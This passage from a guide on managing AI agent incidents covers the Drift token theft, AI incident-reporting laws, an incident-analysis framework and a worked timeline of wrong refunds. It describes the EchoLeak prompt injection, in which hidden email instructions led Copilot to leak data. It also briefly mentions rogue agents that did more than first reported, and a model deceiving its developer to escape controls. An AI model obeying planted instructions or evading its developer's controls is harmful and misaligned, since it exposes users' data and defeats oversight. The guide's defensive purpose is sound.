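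Manage 4 covers what happens around the shutdown. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incident response, recovery and change management. Manage 4.3 calls for an organisation to track incidents and errors and communicate them to those concerned, including affected communities. Because it includes errors, Manage 4.3 is broader than the security definitions and clearly covers a batch of false parcel statuses.

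The seventh of the ten practices, verifying containment before the agent resumes, is harder when the fault was in another company's system. If the tracking company reports that it has fixed its server, the retailer should look up its fifty known parcels again before restoring the assistant's access.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through a chat product called Drift. Its owner, Salesloft, sold it to businesses as an automated agent that talks to website visitors. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that gives one program access to another without a password.

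Salesloft later traced the attack to its GitHub account, which the attackers had entered between March and June. From there they reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens of Drift's customers. Google's threat intelligence group reported that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services.

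On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, twelve days after the first known theft. But on 28 August, Google warned that the attackers had also taken tokens for other connections and had used some to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

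The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, a victim of the theft, published its own account. It learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the attackers copied the text of its customer support cases in an export that took about three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support messages, so Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all, found no sign of misuse and notified the affected customers by 2 September.

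The theft passed through four layers of companies: Salesloft, Salesforce, Cloudflare, and Cloudflare's customers. Those customers could be affected without using Drift themselves. The attackers used the Drift chat agent's keys, and the receiving systems treated them as if they were Drift. It was a cybersecurity incident but not an SI control incident, because the attackers didn't need the agent to do anything.

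The retailer should therefore list the access suppliers have to its systems, as well as its access to theirs. If the tracking company held a token for the order database, for instance to match parcels to orders, the retailer would want to be able to cancel that token itself. It could also limit the token to parcel numbers and block large exports.

### Attacks through a company's own tools

An attacker can also hijack the company's own tool. Suppose the retailer's developers build an AI tool that answers staff questions about refunds, and give it a payments key that can issue refunds as well as look them up. An attacker who took over one employee's login could order goods, keep them and have the tool refund the payments.

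Because the attacker directed the tool, this would be a cybersecurity incident and not primarily an SI control incident, even though an AI system made the payments.

External software may still be the more common source of incidents. Vuksan (2026), who co-founded the supply-chain security company ReversingLabs, argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain. But a company that vets every supplier can still lose money through a tool it built and trusts. In the refund assistant, the orchestration code and the main prompt deserve as much suspicion as parcel tracking, because they are closer to the payments.

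### Reporting to governments

Reporting an incident to a regulator is separate from fixing it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments that can begin without a particular incident.

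Four sets of rules deal specifically with AI incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days |
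| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

Reports under Article 73 go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Model providers report to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for the other harms.

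California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York legislators amended their act to match California's more closely but kept a shorter reporting deadline.

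None of these rules would require anyone to report the thirty wrong refunds. The refund assistant isn't high-risk, the retailer doesn't develop a frontier model, and the tracking and payments companies aren't providers of an AI system here. The duty most likely to affect the retailer comes from data protection law. If planted instructions led the assistant to disclose customers' addresses, the retailer would normally have 72 hours to tell the UK regulator. A supplier that handled the data on the retailer's behalf would have to inform the retailer without undue delay.

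If a serious incident involves the hiring tool, the retailer, as deployer, must immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 requires the vendor to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the Dublin branch discusses the problem internally for ten days before telling the vendor, the vendor may have only five left to get an explanation from the video-scoring company and report.

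Article 73 also restricts the investigation. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authorities. That restriction applies to the vendor, and not to a supplier outside the Act. The video-scoring company could update its model the next morning and destroy the best evidence without breaking Article 73. The vendor's written agreement should require the company to keep a copy of the version it was running. (Article 73 is in the same chapter as Article 72, so for hiring tools it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.)

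Early reports are often wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) describes how both companies had to extend their first accounts of what their agents had done. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report and complete it later. The retailer should do the same with its suppliers and customers, and put a time and version number on each statement.

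The laws also do little to inform downstream customers. Reporting a critical safety incident to California doesn't require a lab to tell the retailer as well, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. A retailer that wants to know about a breach at its lab needs a contract term requiring the lab to disclose it.

### What an incident report should contain

An incident report is useful to others only if they can work out the cause from it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, in which investigators look for a chain of causes. They group the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds, which would apply to the refund assistant as follows:

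- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, system prompt and surrounding code. The retailer's code might trust any recent time stamp.
- Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular case. The tracking tool might return a false status.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The model might overlook a customer's second message, "It came today, please ignore this."

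Ezell and his colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify what went wrong in an agent's behaviour, not to imply that the agent thinks as a person does. The three kinds often occur together, and each needs a different repair. The retailer can change its code, the tracking company can correct its data, and better instructions may help the model read the whole conversation.

To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

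| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Internal documentation and a log of changes to the model and surrounding code |
| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, data it can reach, access requirements | Every attempted call and reply, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

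The version number lets investigators group incidents that involve the same system, and they need it to rerun a case. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access to the original model and code. They also suggest that companies keep full logs for a default period and extend that period when an investigation starts, or where an agent handles money.

Public incident databases rarely contain this material because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after outside researchers reported it. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely causes of all three kinds from public information, but they couldn't determine why the model followed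 the email's instructions. To do that, they would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

The framework is a proposal, and one case worked out from public documents doesn't show how well investigators could use it. It also makes developers and deployers responsible for keeping records, but in a compound system a third party may hold the most useful one. For example, the "tool's state before, during and after" a parcel lookup is on the tracking company's servers, and the framework asks developers and deployers only for what they hold or can obtain. The retailer could close part of this gap by attaching the table's third row to its supplier contracts.

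### A timeline for 400 wrong refunds

Suppose that at 18:00 on a Thursday the tracking company changes its rule for one large courier. Any parcel not scanned that day now appears as "lost in transit", with a new time stamp, though many of these parcels have arrived or are still on their way. The retailer's check for old statuses doesn't catch the errors, because every time stamp is new.

The assistant handles about 1,210 claims in the next 88 hours and pays 400 that it should have refused or delayed. At £40 each, these wrong refunds total £16,000, and there are twenty times as many as the retailer tolerates in a month.

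| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 18:00 | The tracking company changes its rule without the 14 days' notice in its contract | Fault begins |
| Saturday 00:05 | An alert reports that the assistant passed only five claims to staff on Friday, against the usual 20; nobody is on duty to read it | Detect |
| Monday 09:00 | The weekly lookup finds wrong statuses for 17 of 50 known parcels | Detect |
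| Monday 09:30 | An employee confirms with the courier that several "lost" parcels have arrived | Detect |
| Monday 10:00 | The shift manager cuts off the assistant's access to payments, stops the email writer and empties the payment queue | Respond |
| Monday 10:10 | Staff suspend log deletion and save the tool's description and replies | Respond |
| Monday 10:20 | The retailer sends the tracking company ten trace IDs and asks it to preserve its own records | Report |
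| Monday 11:00 | The payments company cancels 30 refunds that are still pending, which leaves 370 | Respond |
| Monday 14:00 | The tracking company confirms the rule change and finds no intruder | Respond |
| Monday 15:00 | Software looks up every parcel again and produces the full list of wrong refunds | Respond |
| Tuesday | A person writes to the 400 customers; the retailer lets them keep small sums and asks for larger ones back | Report |
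| Wednesday | The tracking company restores the old rule | Recover |
| Thursday 10:00 | The known parcels are correct two days running, and the assistant resumes with a £25 limit for a week | Recover |
| Two weeks later | The retailer completes its incident report and claims its costs from the tracking company | Report |

The retailer disengages the assistant before knowing the cause, because an attack is still possible at 10:00. By 14:00 it can rule out a cybersecurity incident, based on what the tracking company has told it. The assistant stayed within its permissions, so this isn't an SI control incident, and the losses fall far short of what the EU considers serious harm. No one has to report the incident to a regulator, although a report would help the tracking company's other customers.

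During the three-day shutdown, staff decide up to 990 claims, which takes up to 99 hours. The retailer also has to decide what it owes customers who did nothing wrong. A customer whose kettle arrived on Saturday may already have spent the refund, so politely asking for it back will work better than demanding it. The retailer shouldn't give the assistant permission to take the money back, because that would add a far more dangerous power just to correct one supplier's mistake.

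Two changes would prevent most of the loss next time. The retailer can count "lost" statuses for each courier every hour and pause refunds when the number jumps. It can also send weekend alerts to someone's phone. If an employee had acted on the alert at 00:05 on Saturday, the fault would have lasted 30 hours instead of 88, and the assistant would have issued about 140 wrong refunds instead of 400.
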